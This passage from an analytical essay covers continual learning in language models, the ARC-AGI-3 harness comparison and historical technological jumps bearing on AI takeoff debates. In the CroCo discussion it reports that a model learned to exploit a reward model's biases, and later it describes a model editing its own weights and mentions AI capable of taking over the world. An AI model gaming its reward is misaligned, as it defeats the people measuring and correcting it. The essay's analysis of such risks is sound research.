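| DPO, new writer every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, new writer every 5 updates | | 78.7% |
| DPO, new writer every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Offline training achieved about half the gain of fully online DPO. In mathematics, training worked as well when the copy of the model that writes the answers was replaced every 100 updates as when it was replaced after every update, so fresh data helped but wasn't needed constantly. At an equal number of updates, the versions should use about the same compute, since they differ mainly in which copy writes the answers. But the team kept the best checkpoint from each run, so total compute may have differed.

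*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that Tang and colleagues also found online training better than training on a fixed dataset, and that increasing model size did not remove the difference.

*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, found the opposite. Offline DPO raised the score by about 0.6, while online DPO left it within 0.2 of the starting point. *CroCo* attributes this to feedback from a separate reward model (a model that scores answers), whose biases the trained model learned to exploit during online training. That can't fully explain the result, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used a separate reward model for general requests, and online training did much better than offline training. Perhaps the reward model in *CroCo* was less reliable for the languages it had to score. Interaction gives a learner more feedback, which can do harm if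 the feedback is wrong.

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest equal-budget test of the theory on tasks with many steps. They trained student models with 4 and 8 billion weights to fix real software bugs, using a 30-billion-weight model as the teacher. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acted, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. The student always learned from what the teacher would have done. All the methods had the same budget for updating the model and collecting attempts.

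On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of such bugs, the students trained with DAgger fixed 27.3% and 29.8%. The best alternative, which also used the students' own attempts, reached 23.4% and 26.2%. Training on recordings of the teacher did no better than that alternative, so DAgger beat copying by at least 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points. On a separate set of 100 bugs, DAgger led the best alternative by only one bug for the smaller model and three for the larger. Li and colleagues also beat copying by letting the student start a task and the teacher finish it, much as *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) had proposed.

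These gains are modest compared with the exponential gaps in the theorems. A pre-trained model can already make plausible attempts at fixing a bug, and the teacher's recordings show successful fixes, so the models were far from the worst case. A bigger difference would be more likely on tasks with no recordings of good performance. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) favours offline training for practical reasons, such as generating the attempts once and reusing them, but concedes that the best examples in the dataset generally limit the result.

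### What compute can and can't buy

Where a simulator or an automatic checker exists, a developer can generate more interaction by using more compute. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a rule for estimating the compute required. Training a model with N weights on D tokens of stored text takes about 6ND FLOP. If the model must first write the text itself, the total is 8ND, a third more.

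Stored demonstrations can also take compute to produce. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) counts the compute its teacher model uses to write demonstrations as part of offline training. The teacher has 70 billion weights and the student 8 billion. By the rule above, each demonstration token takes 140 billion FLOP to write and 48 billion to train on, while each token of the student's own attempts takes 64 billion for both. Interaction therefore uses about a third as much compute per token, although a weak student may need many more tokens because most of its attempts fail. If people wrote the demonstrations, the stored data takes less compute per token.

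In robotics, learning from interaction can take much more compute than offline training, even in simulation. *OGPO* (2026) reports that online training for one set of simulated tasks took about 175 hours on eight A100 chips, while its own offline method took 68 hours on four cheaper chips to train for four such sets. The offline method therefore used about a twentieth as many chip-hours per set.

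In all these cases, interaction makes a task that is impossible to learn from the existing data depend on budget, so a change of scale can make it feasible. But this works only if the simulator or checker is accurate. A firm could train its bookkeeping system with a simulated auditor, but the simulation would contain only what the firm already knew about auditors. Xiao and colleagues list healthcare, education, driving and hazard management as fields where letting a program experiment can be impractical or dangerous.

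When feedback comes only from the world, the number of attempts can matter more than the amount of compute. Suppose an auditor reviews a firm's accounts once a year, and approval depends on 20 choices like those in the phone menus. A single firm might need 21 years to learn what the auditor accepts, however powerful its computers. A developer with 1,024 customers could learn this in two years by trying every combination of the first ten choices in the first year and every combination of the other ten in the second. This works only if all the auditors want the same thing and the customers share their results and tolerate up to 1,024 failures in the first year and 1,023 in the second.

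## Language models that continue to learn after release

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in June 2025 that language models struggle with office work largely because they can't retain what they learn on the job. His essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) describes spending about a hundred hours building tools to clean up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these jobs. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and adjusting, but a model that had learned his preferences after four paragraphs lost them when the session ended.

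Patel compares people who rewrite prompts for a model with frozen weights to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, attempts a Charlie Parker solo and fails, and the teacher improves the notes for a third. Nobody would learn the instrument this way, however good the notes became.

He expected that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because models could do many subtasks but not whole jobs. He thought solving continual learning would bring a "huge discontinuity" in their value. Copies of a model could work in different jobs and combine what they learned, so a single system would in effect learn every job at once. He put even odds on AI doing a small firm's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and on AI learning any white-collar job as easily as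 a person by 2032.

Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel expected continual learning to arrive more gradually. He compared it to in-context learning, which OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which developers are still improving. He predicted that labs would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, that rivals would soon copy it, and that a human-level version might take another 5 to 10 years. The June essay had already predicted a "broken early version", so the two essays differ less than the word "discontinuity" suggests. His view of the consequences changed more. In June he thought a model capable of online learning might quickly become a superintelligence, but in December he did not expect the first developer to make progress to gain a runaway advantage.

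Neither of the dated forecasts has reached its date. METR's finding that recent models can finish some week-long tasks is encouraging for the tax forecast, but those tasks are tidier than preparing a tax return, which involves chasing people for receipts. The editing tools have improved at least a little. In a sponsor's message in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) describes how his team uses xAI's Grok Bot to match his notes on a rough cut to the right moments in the transcript. This is advertising, and matching notes to a transcript is much easier than learning to write the notes Patel would have written.

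The forecast of a release in 2026 has come partly true. In November, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported on Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees that sells what it calls continual learning. Customers connect an openly available model to their own software and collect data on how well the model works, and the platform retrains it automatically. But Trajectory isn't one of the large labs that Patel had in mind, and Inc. Russia reports no measurements of how much the models improve.

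### Where a model could keep what it learns

Developers have several places to put a lesson, and each loses something different.

| Method | What it keeps | Where | Main cost | What disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context | The full text, with intermediate results for every token | Chip memory | Memory and computing that grow with every token | Everything, when the session ends |
| Notes and memory files | Summaries and instructions in words | Ordinary storage | Writing, finding and rereading the notes | Whatever the notes leave out |
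| Frequent fine-tuning | Changed or additional weights | A new version of the model | Preparing data, retraining and testing | Older skills, if training overwrites them |
| Weight updates during use | Weights that change as text arrives | A separate memory for each user | Extra computing for every answer | Older lessons, which fade or get overwritten |

The first two don't change the model's weights. If they're enough, continual learning needs only more memory and better software around the model; otherwise, it needs a new way of training.

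### Three years of work in a context window

The simplest way for a model to remember a conversation is to keep all of it. For each token in its context window, the model stores intermediate results in a key-value cache and uses them when it processes later tokens.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasts and hardware, has estimated how much context a worker's experience would fill. A person might go through about 40,000 tokens a day in reading and thinking, or about 44 million in three years. GPT-6 Astra's window holds 1.05 million tokens, according to the software vendor Beam AI, so it would be full after 26 days. Three years of experience would need a window about 42 times as large.

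Systems with enough memory for this already exist. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights needs about 131 kilobytes of cache per token, so one user's cache for three years would take about 5.8 terabytes. Nesov puts the memory of a closely linked set of chips at 0.64 to 1.44 terabytes for the eight-chip servers of early 2025, 14 for the systems that followed later that year, 20 for those of 2026 and 147 for one due in 2028. One user's cache would therefore occupy about 40% of a 14-terabyte system, and most leading models are much bigger than this version of Llama 3.

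Whether hardware growth will be enough depends on which systems developers sized today's million-token windows for. If it was the old eight-chip servers, a hundredfold increase in memory by 2028 is more than enough. If it was the 20-terabyte systems, memory grows only about sevenfold, which allows a window of 7.7 million tokens, or about six months of work. Recent experience supports the lower figure. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already hold roughly 2 million tokens. GPT-6 Astra's window is smaller, even though memory per system has grown more than tenfold. The comparison is rough because Google uses its own chips, but other developers seem to have used much of the new memory for something else, perhaps larger models or more users.

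As a text gets longer, the computation needed to read it grows faster than the memory. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so reading a text 42 times as long from scratch takes about 1,750 times as many comparisons. Keeping the cache avoids rereading the text, but the model still has to compare each new token with everything in the cache.

Nesov's figure is also based on a person's pace, and AI agents process text much faster. A single attempt at AISI's simulated network attack, which would take a person 20 hours, could use 100 million tokens, more than twice Nesov's total for three years.

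A model may also use its context badly. In one Google experiment, models received material on two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang, in the same context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that models using ordinary in-context learning lost much of what they had learned of Manchu after Kalamang was added. More memory wouldn't have helped, since the Manchu text was still in the context.

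Hardware growth alone therefore probably won't make context a substitute for weight updates by 2028. Nesov also proposes reinforcement learning that rewards models for using very long contexts well. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI is more confident, and Transformer quotes him as saying that continued scaling will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". But with context alone, a thousand copies of a model would have a thousand separate memories and no simple way to merge them. Patel's system that learns every job at once would need to merge them.

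### Notes and the ARC-AGI-3 result

Notes take up far less room. If a system condenses each day's 40,000 tokens to 1,000, three years of notes come to 1.1 million tokens, about enough to fill Astra's context window, and the system can leave most of them in files until it needs them. Coding agents already work like this. They load a file of instructions at the start of a session, and when the context fills, they replace it with a summary, which engineers call compaction.

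The summary can omit details the model later needs. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an optimisation that he and the agent had worked hard to find, because the reason for it wasn't in the summary. He expects worse results outside software, where much of what people know is hard to put into words.

The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 has given a good measurement of how much this can matter. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and then win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results in two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model's moves to the game and decides what the model sees next. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the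 notes it chose to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserved the model's private reasoning between moves and used compaction when the history grew long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
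| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results from each harness. At equal effort, the smallest gap is about 36 points. The gap comes from a change of method around a fixed model. Extra compute can't explain it, because the adapter cost between 34% and 60% less at every effort level. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at maximum effort, so no amount of reasoning within the range ARC Prize tested made up for the lost context.

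OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3%, with only a sixth as much output, once OpenAI retained its reasoning and turned on compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. OpenAI has an interest in better scores for its models, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with this account. Part of the gain may come from the model's familiarity with the new setup, since OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained.

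The model also affected the scores. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below 40%. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7% on the games that ARC Prize keeps private. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, and so attributed the effect of the new harness to the new model.

The difference most relevant to Patel's complaint is between the notes and the retained reasoning. Astra's notes were unusually good, using a compact notation it had invented for objects, rules and plans, but they preserved much less of what it needed than the reasoning did. However, the reasoning only had to last for one game. Neither harness tests whether a model that has played fifty games is better at the fifty-first. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike an editor's preferences.

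### Retraining on recent work

Fine-tuning stores what a model learns in its weights. A firm could record its bookkeeping system's work each week, along with people's corrections, and train the model on the record. At 6 FLOP per weight and token, one pass over 44 million tokens would take a model with 100 billion weights about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The largest training runs take millions of times as much, so the amount of computation doesn't prevent firms from doing this.

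The data are a bigger problem. A raw record of a week's work doesn't show which of several hundred decisions made the accounts good or bad. Training on it can also cause catastrophic forgetting. Transformer describes two common remedies. Developers can mix old material into the new data or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small additional set. The additional set takes about as much memory as a short phone video, but it can't store a large change in skill. Transformer also mentions some evidence that larger models forget more. If so, scale wouldn't solve the problem.

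In his December essay, Patel objects mainly to the labor of preparing training for each task. At a dinner he describes, a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to classify such images would be easy. Patel agrees, but argues that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and that nobody will build a training pipeline for each small task in each laboratory. If preparing examples and tests costs $5,000, and the task takes an employee two hours a month at $50 an hour, the firm would need more than four years to recover the cost. Such a task is too expensive to automate, but a cheaper way of preparing the training would make automation feasible without any new learning algorithm.

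Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, thinks simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably have solved Patel's editing problems. A model could run the training loop itself, but nobody had made this into an easy product. Trajectory is now trying to sell a similar product. Its customers include the chipmaker Nvidia and Harvey, which uses the platform to train models in the details of contract analysis. Investors valued Trajectory at $300 million.

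Researchers have also tried to skip the training run. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's essay *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* points to Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI published in February 2026. Sakana trains a second network to predict, from a document, the adapter that thousands of ordinary training steps would have produced. Once trained, this network produces an adapter almost at once.

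An adapter works only with the model it was trained for, so a firm that switches to a better model has to train a new adapter, but it can keep its written notes. Changing the weights also puts earlier safety tests in doubt. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warns that tests done before release may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. A developer that retrained daily would need tests quick enough to run every day.

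### Weights that change during use

A more ambitious approach updates some of the weights while the model is reading, which researchers often call test-time training. Google's Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory network to the model. For each piece of text, the model produces a key k and a value v, and the memory M learns to return the value when it receives the key. In simplified form, each update is

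S = η × (previous S) − θ × gradient of ‖M(k) − v‖²

new M = (1 − α) × M + S

The gradient is large when the memory's answer is far from v, so surprising text changes the memory most. The step size θ controls how fast the memory learns, η controls how much of the last change carries over into the next, and α controls how fast the memory forgets. If α stayed at 0.001, stored information would fade to half its strength after about 690 updates. In Titans these settings vary with the text, and the model learns how to set them during ordinary training beforehand.

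Titans' memory stays the same size however much text the model processes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that Titans stayed above 90% accuracy on a test that requires combining facts scattered through a million tokens. But the model has to calculate gradients as it runs, and each user needs a separate memory. Providers of ordinary models, by contrast, save money by running many users' requests through the same weights. The largest Titans model had only 760 million weights.

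Nested Learning, which most of the same researchers published in November 2025, extends the idea to more of the network. In an ordinary transformer, the attention mechanism adapts to every new token but stores nothing permanently, and the weights hold what the model learned in training but don't change afterward. The resulting design, Hope, adds layers that change at different speeds between these two extremes. The fast layers pick up new information, and the slow ones are supposed to retain what remains useful.

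In the experiments closest to current products, the team replaced part of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 with these layers and trained the modified model on another 15 billion tokens. In the test with Manchu and Kalamang, each additional memory level restored more of the first language, and with three levels the model did nearly as well as if it had studied only one language. A separate version of Hope, after fine-tuning, stayed above 90% on the scattered-facts test at 10 million tokens. Ordinary transformers were still better at recalling details from short texts.

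If every weight differed from user to user, a private copy of the 8-billion-weight model would take about 16 gigabytes, whether the user had worked with it for a day or three years. The key-value cache for three years would be about 360 times as large. For very long use, storing information in weights would therefore cost the provider much less than keeping it in context, as long as the provider can run thousands of different copies efficiently.

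The modified Llama also did better than in-context learning at acquiring new categories one after another, though none of Google's results shows a model getting better at a job. Learning categories in sequence has long been the field's standard exercise, and *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) argues that methods which do well on it often fail on other problems, such as robotics. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* concludes that the field spent years on the wrong problems. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, complains that tests of agents measure how capable an agent is rather than how much it learns.

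Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning wasn't a breakthrough and probably makes a model "forget a little bit less". People still have to supply neatly prepared data, whereas a worker has to notice what is worth learning. Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that it was enough. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more hopeful about forgetting, which he calls "totally curable". Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* presents the company Sutton co-founded to build agents that learn continuously. Sequoia invests in the field and led Trajectory's funding round.

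In some experiments, a model controls how its own weights are changed. In SEAL, from June 2025, a model writes its own training examples and then trains on them. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a more direct method from November 2026. Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues gave a model access to its 27 billion weights, some graded mathematics answers and a programming workspace without training tools. The model could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. In the second version of the experiment, it submitted three edits in eight sessions. The best raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, another raised it by 4.0 points, and the third made no significant difference. Three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that damaged them.

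Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. The experiment shows that a model can sometimes improve its own weights, but not that it can do so repeatedly, as continual learning requires. The Rio Times also reports that GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised the small model's score on the MATH-500 test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a small change seems more likely to have brought out an ability the model already had than to have taught it mathematics.

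In August 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The experiments with Titans, Hope and self-editing models are still far from a satisfying solution, though labs may have better unpublished results.

### Byrnes's argument against frozen weights

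Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that the approaches that leave the weights unchanged will fail, however large the context and however good the notes. Pre-training is a form of imitation learning, and it imitates people, who learn as they work by changing the connections in their brains. The network's weights no longer change once pre-training ends, so to imitate a person who is learning, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its temporary calculations, which Byrnes considers impossible. Engineers could add a loop that collects data and retrains the network, but then the learning would come from the loop rather than from imitation.

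Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model won't be able to answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. At every new token, the model starts again at its first layer, where all these words are unfamiliar, and it has only a fixed number of layers in which to build one idea on another. A person would take weeks or months to learn from the same books, but would then understand a sentence about eigenvectors immediately.

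One commenter objects that the model can escape the limit on depth by writing out what it has understood. A good explanation of matrices in the model's own words, along with its cache entry, would have much the same effect as a change in the weights. Byrnes answers that such notes are only more textbook material, and that existing textbooks already explain matrices well. He thinks no text could make eigenvectors intelligible to the model within a single pass.

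The theorems by Merrill and Sabharwal support the objection in principle, since a frozen transformer could run a learning algorithm by writing out enough steps. Byrnes accepts this but thinks it is unrealistic, because the model would be following steps without understanding them. The theorems don't settle the dispute, since they don't show that training would find suitable weights.

Byrnes's argument is most convincing against models trained only by imitation. Current models also go through reinforcement learning, which can reward them for writing notes that later prove useful. Astra's notation for the puzzle games shows that a model with frozen weights can define new symbols and use them well. Given a programming workspace, Astra also wrote tools for particular games, such as a maze solver, and a program works even if the model has forgotten why. But the rules of a small game don't build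 on one another as deeply as the concepts of linear algebra do, so this success doesn't refute his argument.

By his account, nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. A small model might fail simply because it is weak at all mathematics, and testing a large one would require a full training run. The commenter doubts that automating AI research would require learning this deep, even if Byrnes is right, because the models already know the relevant mathematics and computer science.

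### Slow learners with many copies

Greenblatt sees the difference between how people and models learn at work as one of degree. In his view, people learn mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models could do the same, but they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each experience. Developers are improving models in both respects. If he's right, models won't need any particular discovery to learn on the job, and more tasks will become feasible as the two weaknesses shrink.

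Greenblatt also estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ FLOP of computing in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ FLOP soon, about 3,300 times as much. A model that learned as efficiently as a person, for the same amount of computing, would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. This supports Patel's talk of a discontinuity, but only if a method reaches human efficiency in one step and needs no more computing than a brain does. Greenblatt expects developers to compensate for inefficient learning with more data and more practice environments, and to automate AI research before any model learns as efficiently as the best people. The effect would also come more slowly if efficient learning takes a great deal of computing.

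The ARC-AGI-3 results support his view. Working in the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many, so it learned these games from less experience than people did. But it could easily judge its own work, because the game shows when a level is complete. An editor, by contrast, might wait weeks to find out whether viewers liked a clip, and even then wouldn't know why.

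Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that an inefficient learner can still learn quickly if it has enough copies. In the scenario, developers retrain their models every week and then every day on data from real jobs, until AI researchers find something better. In his reply to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he treats all the copies of a model as one organisation, which could notice a missing skill, build practice environments for it and train on the results. If a model needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person, a skill that takes a person six months to learn would take the model 500 years of experience, which 20,000 copies could gather in about nine days.

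Pooling works only for skills that the copies have in common. Five copies learning habits unique to one firm would need a hundred years to gather the same amount of experience. Kokotajlo gives the example of fighting a war, which a model couldn't practise in a thousand places at once. Patel's complaint was largely about knowledge specific to one firm, since most jobs depend on how a particular company works. He also suspects that even shared experience brings diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants would learn much more than the next thousand. Pooling could therefore make models good at general bookkeeping within weeks, but each would still have to learn from a few corrections how one firm wants its accounts done.

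## Whether new methods arrive weak or strong

Patel expects continual learning to start out poor and improve over years, as in-context learning did. If most new methods arrive that way, people will have time to see the weak versions and adjust. A new method causes a jump only if its first useful version is far better than what people used before.

### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts spent several years collecting possible cases of sudden technological progress, and offered a bounty for good suggestions. For each case it chose measures with historical data, such as the amount of cotton a person could clean per day for Whitney's cotton gin. It then calculated how many years of earlier progress each new record equaled. This produced 38 trends in about 21 areas (one passage of the write-up says 37).

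*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events in which progress clearly jumped more than a century ahead of an established trend. The sizes below come mostly from AI Impacts' main page on the study.

| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| Steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
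| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
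| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Several of these record-breakers were not much use because they were far ahead on one measure but poor on others that mattered to their users. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages over about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month. The Great Eastern never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

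AI Impacts found the same pattern in the rest of the study. Large jumps occurred in 11 of 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as ship size, but in none of the six that tracked how well a product did its main job. Grace adds that the three measures of overall value, which count costs as well as performance, had no jumps of any size. The samples are small and value is hard to measure, but these results suggest that jumps are rarer in the things buyers care about most.

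### Nuclear weapons and the first Atlantic flight

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the old rate, a fourfold gain every thousand years, the rise from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 5,600 years, roughly in line with AI Impacts' figure of 7,000 years.

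Grace points to four things that might explain the jump. Fission was a new source of energy, far more concentrated than any chemical one. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably much more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time physicists realised that such a bomb was possible, it was already worth building at enormous scale. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, so a small enough bomb doesn't explode.

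The engineers' circumstances also mattered. One AI Impacts researcher compared the early history of many inventions and concluded that first versions are almost always too poor to be useful, and that the atomic bomb is the clearest exception. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce material, so its engineers solved many practical problems before testing anything. The laser had a comparable physical advantage over other light sources, but experiments were cheap, and the first laser wasn't very useful.

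The transatlantic flight was a different kind of jump, because planes became faster every year before they could fly far enough to affect the record for crossing the ocean. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a substantial jump. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing takes about 1,600 miles. When planes had enough range in 1919, the crossing took 16 hours, at about four times the speed of the best liner.

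The plane arrived weak, 16 years before the jump in transatlantic speed. Its range improved gradually until it could cross the Atlantic, and all the gains in speed since 1903 then counted toward the crossing record at once. Missiles followed the same pattern. A missile flies unpowered most of the way, so it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, and that was far faster than any plane. Grace observes that anyone following the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted this second jump.

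An AI system could make the same kind of jump. Suppose one can close a firm's books in an hour but makes too many mistakes to be trusted. Once its error rate is low enough, the time needed to close the books falls from weeks to an hour, although the system has been that fast for years. AI Impacts considers a similar case, in which self-driving cars are much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to use. It replies that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers already do with navigation, but concedes that drivers can't use a computer's speed in this way.

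### How common jumps are

About a third of the trends (12 of 38) had a large and robust jump, but AI Impacts chose trends it suspected had one. It therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. Some of the figures could also be too low, because AI Impacts studied some trends only for short periods.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid this problem by starting from a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology and read about each one. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

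Some of those twelve would fail AI Impacts' stricter test. Sempere assumed that a third would pass, because about a third of AI Impacts' trends had. That leaves 4 of 50 technologies, or roughly 10%. A member of the AI Impacts team objected that the trends in its study had already survived some screening. But eight of Sempere's technologies were also in that study, and three of them had large and robust jumps. At that rate, four or five of his twelve would pass, so the estimate hardly changes.

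Among the technologies with a large jump, the average wait before the jump was 88 years, counting from 1750 or from when work on the technology began, whichever is later. (Sempere left out printing, which jumped much earlier.) That implies about a 1% chance of a jump each year. Multiplying this by the 10% chance that a technology has a large jump at all gives 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' average. The two estimates are not independent, however, because Sempere took the one-third figure from AI Impacts. For AI, he raised the estimates to a 30% chance of a large jump at some point and, if there is one, a 2% chance each year, but he says he had no formal method for this.

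Sempere relied on quick judgments and suspects that his interest in jumps led him to see too many. But his material includes a convincing case of a method that arrived strong. The first commercially successful machine for blowing glass bottles, from 1905, made a gross of bottles for 10 to 12 cents, compared with $1.80 by hand. Counting only commercially successful machines, however, leaves out any earlier ones that didn't work well enough to sell.

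### What the base rate leaves out

AI Impacts' base rate leaves out rises from zero, so it leaves out tasks that go from infeasible to feasible. AI Impacts described the exclusion of rises from zero when it had verified only about five jumps, but the same exclusion must apply to its later figures, because it measures them in the same way.

The exclusion is narrower than it sounds, however, because people could often already do the task another way. No telegraph had carried a message across the Atlantic before 1858, and no plane had flown across nonstop before 1919. The study still includes both events, because ships had been crossing for centuries and provided a trend to compare them with.

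Other methods became feasible without causing a jump. AI Impacts doubts that radio caused a jump in the speed of short messages across the Atlantic, since the telegraph already existed. Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in US syphilis deaths either. According to Grace, the fastest fall came slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely, and the previous drug was already effective, though terrible to take.

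The base rate therefore measures how often a new method jumps far ahead of the existing way of doing a task, which is rare even in a sample chosen for jumps. It is relevant to most office work, which people already do, but not to tasks that nobody could do by any means, such as proving a theorem that every mathematician had failed to prove.

For those tasks, AI Impacts relies on its argument that an important new ability would also show up in some broader measure. New inventions sometimes start high on measures that don't matter. The first plane was 40 feet wide, but nobody was trying to build wide flying machines. AI Impacts can't think of a case where the measure was important, though it admits that it may not have looked properly at very broad measures.

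### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made an influential argument that new methods arrive weak in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay in September 2021, and the two then debated the subject in an online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Christiano argues that before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI system, someone can build a slightly worse one that is also extremely valuable. If some sum could buy a system capable of taking over the world, half that sum could have bought one six months earlier that merely transformed it, and the buyer would have made enormous profits in the meantime. Investors would therefore fund the weaker system first, and as investment grew, developers would use up the easy gains. So Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles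 within a single year.

In the debate, Christiano said that the size of a jump depends mainly on whether people build the first version of a method before or after the point when it would be a very big deal. He thinks they build it somewhat before, when it is nearly useless, and that later versions become more useful with each year of research.

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems will come first but doubts that they will matter. He argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but can't get even a tenth of the way to the Moon. No currency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions.

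Yudkowsky's clearest example is the nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction dies out. If it is 1.001 times as large, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations. The two reactors would be almost identical, and engineers might build one an hour after the other. He expects AI that can improve itself to have a threshold like this.

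He also doubts that investors will find the right method in time. The Wright brothers accounted for a tiny part of all spending on transport. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, many companies were investing billions in software, but no other medium-sized team with a large company's computers was trying to build anything similar. Only a few people may believe in the combination of ideas that works.

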